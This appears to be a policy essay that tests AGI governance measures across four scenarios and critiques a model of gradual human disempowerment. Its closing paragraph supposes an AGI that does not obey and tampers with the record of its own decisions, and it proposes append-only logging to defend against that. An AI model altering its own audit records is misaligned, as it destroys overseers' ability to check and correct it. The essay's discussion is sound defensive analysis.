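Suppose the court can handle 10,000 claims a month, receives 6,000 and needs two years to call up its reserve. If monthly claims rise by 1,000 each year, it should start calling up the reserve when they reach 8,000. If they rise by 4,000 each year, it should have started at 2,000, so it is already too late. Waiting for evidence works only if the institution can still respond before the problem exceeds its capacity.

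### Four contrasting futures

AGI could arrive early (within about three years) or late (after about 2045), the state or private actors could adopt it first, and access could be restricted or open. These three uncertainties give eight possible futures. The four below contrast well because each outcome appears in two of them, and each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties appears in one.

- Security lead (early, state first, restricted): the police, tax office and armed forces get AGI from a few licensed developers, while courts and citizens' groups wait.
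- Open flood (early, society first, open): anyone can download a capable model, and companies, campaigners and criminals all use it before most agencies have signed a contract.
- Slow contest (late, state first, open): agencies adopt AGI first, but citizens can get similar models, and everyone has had two decades to prepare.
- Company lead (late, society first, restricted): a few companies control AGI, use it throughout their businesses and rent it to everyone else, including the government.

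The table shows how the six variables and labour's leverage would probably move in each future. The entries follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts, and the four futures may not be equally likely.

| Variable | Security lead | Open flood | Slow contest | Company lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Officials gain, opponents gain little | Everyone gains, including criminals | Officials gain first, then citizens | Companies gain most |
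| Legibility | The state sees far more | The state loses track of much activity | The state sees more, then people learn to hide | Companies see more than the state |
| Monitoring and compliance costs | Monitoring becomes much cheaper | Compliance and evasion become cheaper, inspectors lag | Both costs fall | Companies comply cheaply, inspectors lag |
| Scalability | Agencies speed up, courts fall behind | Agencies and courts fall behind | Most public bodies expand in time | Agencies depend on rented systems |
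| Privacy tools | Weak or illegal | Strong for skilled users | Strong and widely available | Available on companies' terms |
| Identity verification | The state can check anyone | Impostors outpace the checks | Good standards have time to spread | Companies issue the credentials |
| Labour's leverage | Falls fast, first in government | Falls fast, first in companies | Falls slowly | Falls slowly, first in companies |

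### What persists and what reverses

Four results hold in every column:

1. Someone can investigate an individual far more cheaply than today. In Security lead it is the police, while in Open flood it could also be a blackmailer.
2. Courts get more work. Agencies that make faster decisions produce more appeals, and citizens and companies with AGI bring more lawsuits. The exception would be a government that stopped people from appealing.
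3. A familiar voice or a photograph of a driving licence becomes poor proof of identity. Restricting AGI would not prevent this, because weaker models can already fake both.
4. Workers lose leverage. This is the least certain of the four, because it assumes that AGI becomes cheaper than most workers and that people do not insist on dealing with humans.

Other results reverse from one future to another. The state learns much more about its citizens in the Security lead future and loses track of much of what they do in the Open flood future. Easier coordination helps whoever adopts AGI first, so it could strengthen a protest movement or the ministry trying to suppress it. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that AGI will empower the state, or that it will empower citizens, without specifying who gets it first.

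Open access also has opposite effects, giving citizens a defence when the state is ahead but adding to the overload when private actors are ahead and agencies are struggling. The table alone is not enough to establish this, because Security lead and Slow contest differ in arrival date as well as access. A better comparison keeps the date early and the state ahead, and changes only the access. Citizens' groups could then download something close to the ministry's system within months, which would help those that could afford to run it. In this case, opening access would reduce the state's advantage but would not restore the balance, because the courts would still have had no time to prepare.

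### Testing four policies

Policies can go through the same test, by asking where each would fail and whether a change would fix it.

An audit trail records what data an automated system used, which version made the decision and who last changed its rules. It would be useful in all four futures, because people need it to appeal a decision. It fails in Security lead if the government exempts its security services, and in Company lead if the supplier keeps the records and calls them a trade secret. A law could fix both problems by requiring a copy that a court can open. Storage is no obstacle, because if each record takes 100 kilobytes, a million decisions a year would fit in 100 gigabytes, less than most laptops hold.

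Privacy-preserving identity, which lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest, is most useful in Open flood, where impostors are everywhere. It is most dangerous when there is only one issuer, whether the state in Security lead or a company in Company lead, so it needs the competing issuers and paper alternative described earlier. In the late futures, someone may already have found a flaw in the cryptography, so the system needs parts that its operators can replace.

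The case for hiring technical staff in the public sector is strong, but it depends on where they work. Sarma and colleagues say it is worthwhile to invest in expertise and in the capacity to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through methods nobody uses today. They judge these investments mainly by their value to the American government. In Security lead, more engineers in the interior ministry would worsen the balance of power unless courts, legislatures and auditors had engineers too. Staff may also leave for companies that pay several times as much, especially in Company lead.

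Expiry dates on surveillance powers make a legislature vote again to keep them. These dates matter most in the Security lead scenario, but legislators can renew powers out of habit. The US Congress set section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records, to expire at the end of 2005, but extended it repeatedly, and it lapsed only in 2020. A five-year limit would also be too long if police capabilities changed completely in one year. The power could instead expire after two years or when the police adopt a much more capable system, whichever comes first. In the Open flood scenario, a useful power might lapse during a crime wave, so the law should allow a short emergency extension.

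None of the four policies passes in its simplest form, but all pass fairly well once an independent body can check the state or company that runs them. In the Security lead scenario, they all become much weaker if the government can abolish that body at will.

### Economic policies

Protecting workers' leverage requires different remedies, and economists have begun to compare them across scenarios. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine how AI could affect American federal debt under different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They conclude that policies that work across these scenarios would be especially valuable.

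*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies for managing AI's economic disruption. It considers their durability across scenarios, feasibility, welfare and resilience, and agency and democratic empowerment. Judging welfare and democratic power separately is useful because a monthly government payment could protect living standards in all four futures without giving people any leverage.

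A Google DeepMind paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 measures across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that hardly uses human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy that starts from a negative income tax and support for selected industries. Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. If it paid half the difference between a household's income and $40,000, a household earning $30,000 would get $5,000, and would get $20,000 if it lost all its earnings.

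This policy suits an uncertain future because payments rise with job losses, so nobody has to predict whether those will come in 2028 or 2048. But the bill rises just as revenue from employment taxes falls, and in the Company scenario a few companies would have to pay most of it. The policy therefore protects household incomes across different futures much more reliably than it protects citizens' power.

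The paper evaluated the measures with an automated method, which provides weaker evidence than a trial with real households would. Jacobs and Imas both work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would probably pay some of the taxes that such policies require. The DeepMind Institute, which published their essay, presents its essays as the authors' ideas, not Google's official view.

Governments can also prepare responses in stages. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance, help for particular sectors and relief for basic needs if unemployment reaches 10%. For unprecedented unemployment, it suggests new taxes and considers a basic income, a public wealth fund or shared ownership of companies. Anthropic is less certain about this last stage, which also affects labour's leverage most. People gain more bargaining power from shares if they receive them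 before their labour loses its value.

### Triggers that someone can observe

Sarma and colleagues advise matching the trigger for each policy to the type of danger. Security measures should respond to the demonstrated capabilities of AI systems. Measures for workers can respond to observed job losses, wages and productivity, but governments must build the means to respond years in advance. For instance, a state cannot design a new unemployment insurance system in the month when people need it.

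They also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what it means once AI has crossed it. Xavier, by contrast, wants stricter access controls, independent review or suspension to start automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear.

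A faulty test could set off an automatic ban, but a trigger with no consequences is easy to ignore. A reasonable compromise is for the trigger to start a public review with a deadline, and to automatically impose only steps that are easy to reverse, such as checking a larger sample of decisions.

The triggers below follow this approach. The numbers are illustrative, and each country would have to adjust them to its own starting point.

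| Variable | Observable trigger | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Investigators confirm that AI agents recruited people for a crime without telling them its purpose | Duties of agent developers and hiring platforms |
| Legibility | An independent test identifies half of a sample of pseudonymous writers for under $10 each | How long public bodies and companies may keep data |
| Monitoring and compliance costs | Fines for an offence double in a year but the offence does not become more common | The size of the fine and the exceptions |
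| Scalability | Submissions pass 80% of what an agency can handle | Staffing, software and the rules that create the work |
| Privacy tools | Requests for court orders to open protected data double in a year | Time that judges spend on each request |
| Identity verification | The price of renting someone's verified credential falls below $10 | Limits on credentials and accounts |
| Labour's leverage | Employment taxes fall by 5 percentage points as a share of revenue | Ownership, taxes and labour law |

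Unemployment is a more familiar measure of harm to workers. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that Andy Hall, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, hypothesises that a real political backlash will come once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI. In the United States, that would be more than three million extra people out of work. Hall fears that bad populist ideas will win if nobody has prepared better ones by then, and he wants AI companies to concentrate on measuring AI's effects. His threshold is untested, and it concerns public anger rather than workers' bargaining power. Workers could lose much of that power while they still had jobs, if employers could credibly threaten to replace them.

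Reviews also need to be frequent. Xavier suggests a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold between half-yearly reviews and eightfold between annual ones. The people who measure a trigger should also be independent of anyone who would look bad if it were met, because an agency could keep its workload below a trigger of 80% of capacity by making its forms harder to find.

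### Preparing too early or too late

Sarma and colleagues give the main arguments for and against acting early. If AGI arrives early and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe and easy to see. If it arrives late, the staff governments hired and the evaluation methods they developed too soon would still be useful. But early rules can favour large companies, discourage research and divert money from present problems. These harms are easier to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

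A simple calculation can settle some of these disputes without agreed probabilities. Suppose a preparation costs c now and prevents a loss of h if AGI arrives early, while a late arrival would leave time to prepare later. Preparing now is worthwhile if

chance of early arrival > c / h

An audit trail that costs $5 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if AGI arrives early is worth building if the chance of early arrival is above 2.5%. An official who puts that chance at 10% and another who puts it at 60% should both build it. If it cost $80 million, the threshold would be 40% and the two officials would disagree. Better forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding on expensive preparations.

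If h is a catastrophe, the formula seems to justify almost any spending, even when the chance is tiny. Sarma and colleagues also point out this weakness in the general argument. The answer is to compare preparations with one another and count the harm each could do. For example, giving the police emergency access to everyone's messages might help in Open flood, but in Security lead it would hand the state a great deal of power, which a later government might refuse to give up. This is a good reason to act early on cheap, reversible measures and to demand much more evidence for ones that would be hard to undo, but not to postpone measures that take years to build, such as support for displaced workers.

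### What changing the numbers cannot test

A plan can do well in hundreds of simulated futures and still fail if the simulation leaves out something important. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one possible omission. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger risks. In Sahoo's theory, governments hand decisions to AGI because people seem slow in a crisis. Officials then lose the skills they need to question it, so they hand over more. Past some point, governments can no longer realistically rebuild those skills.

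The model's main equation is

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δD − α)

Capacity means officials' ability to challenge and change AGI's recommendations. D is the share of decisions they have delegated, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes their capacity, and α is the loss from disuse, which applies only when they do not use it. Sahoo tries three sets of values:

| δ | α | Years until the point of no return |
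|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 |
| 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 |

Sahoo concludes that the date varies greatly but the point of no return is "not an artifact of specific parameters". The three runs do not support this, because capacity cannot grow in the printed equation, and changing δ and α affects only how fast it falls.

Suppose officials delegate everything, their skills go unused, and the point of no return is 20% of the original capacity. Sahoo's values then give losses of 5%, 17% or 30% a year. Now suppose training and recruitment restore 5% of the missing capacity each year.

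| Yearly loss | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reaches 20% after about 31 years | Settles at 50% |
| 17% | Reaches 20% after about 9 years | Settles at 23% |
| 30% | Reaches 20% after about 5 years | Reaches 20% after about 6 years |

If one term is added to the equation, two of the three cases never reach the point of no return. Sahoo could reply that governments will not pay for the recovery because AGI seems cheaper. That may be true, but it is a political claim that needs separate evidence. Sahoo also reports simulations in which a full package of reforms lets capacity recover, so those simulations must include something that the printed equation lacks.

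The historical evidence is not much help. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. The 2007 figures imply total federal spending of about $174 billion, but the actual total was about $2.7 trillion.

The theory could still be right about the danger. Sahoo suggests useful things to measure, such as how often people challenge AGI's recommendations. A falling rate could mean that officials have stopped thinking or that the system makes fewer mistakes. An agency could tell these apart by planting known errors and counting how many its staff catch.

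The four futures in the scenario table vary AGI's arrival date, access to it and the order of adoption, but all assume that AGI arrives, becomes affordable and obeys whoever runs it. If progress plateaus, as in one of the OECD's scenarios, audit trails and expiry dates would still be worthwhile, because governments already use much weaker software to make automated decisions and watch people. If AGI does not reliably obey, some of the policies would need a different design. For example, a system that can break into other computers could also alter the record of its own decisions, so an agency would have to send each entry to a separate machine that can add records but not change or erase them.
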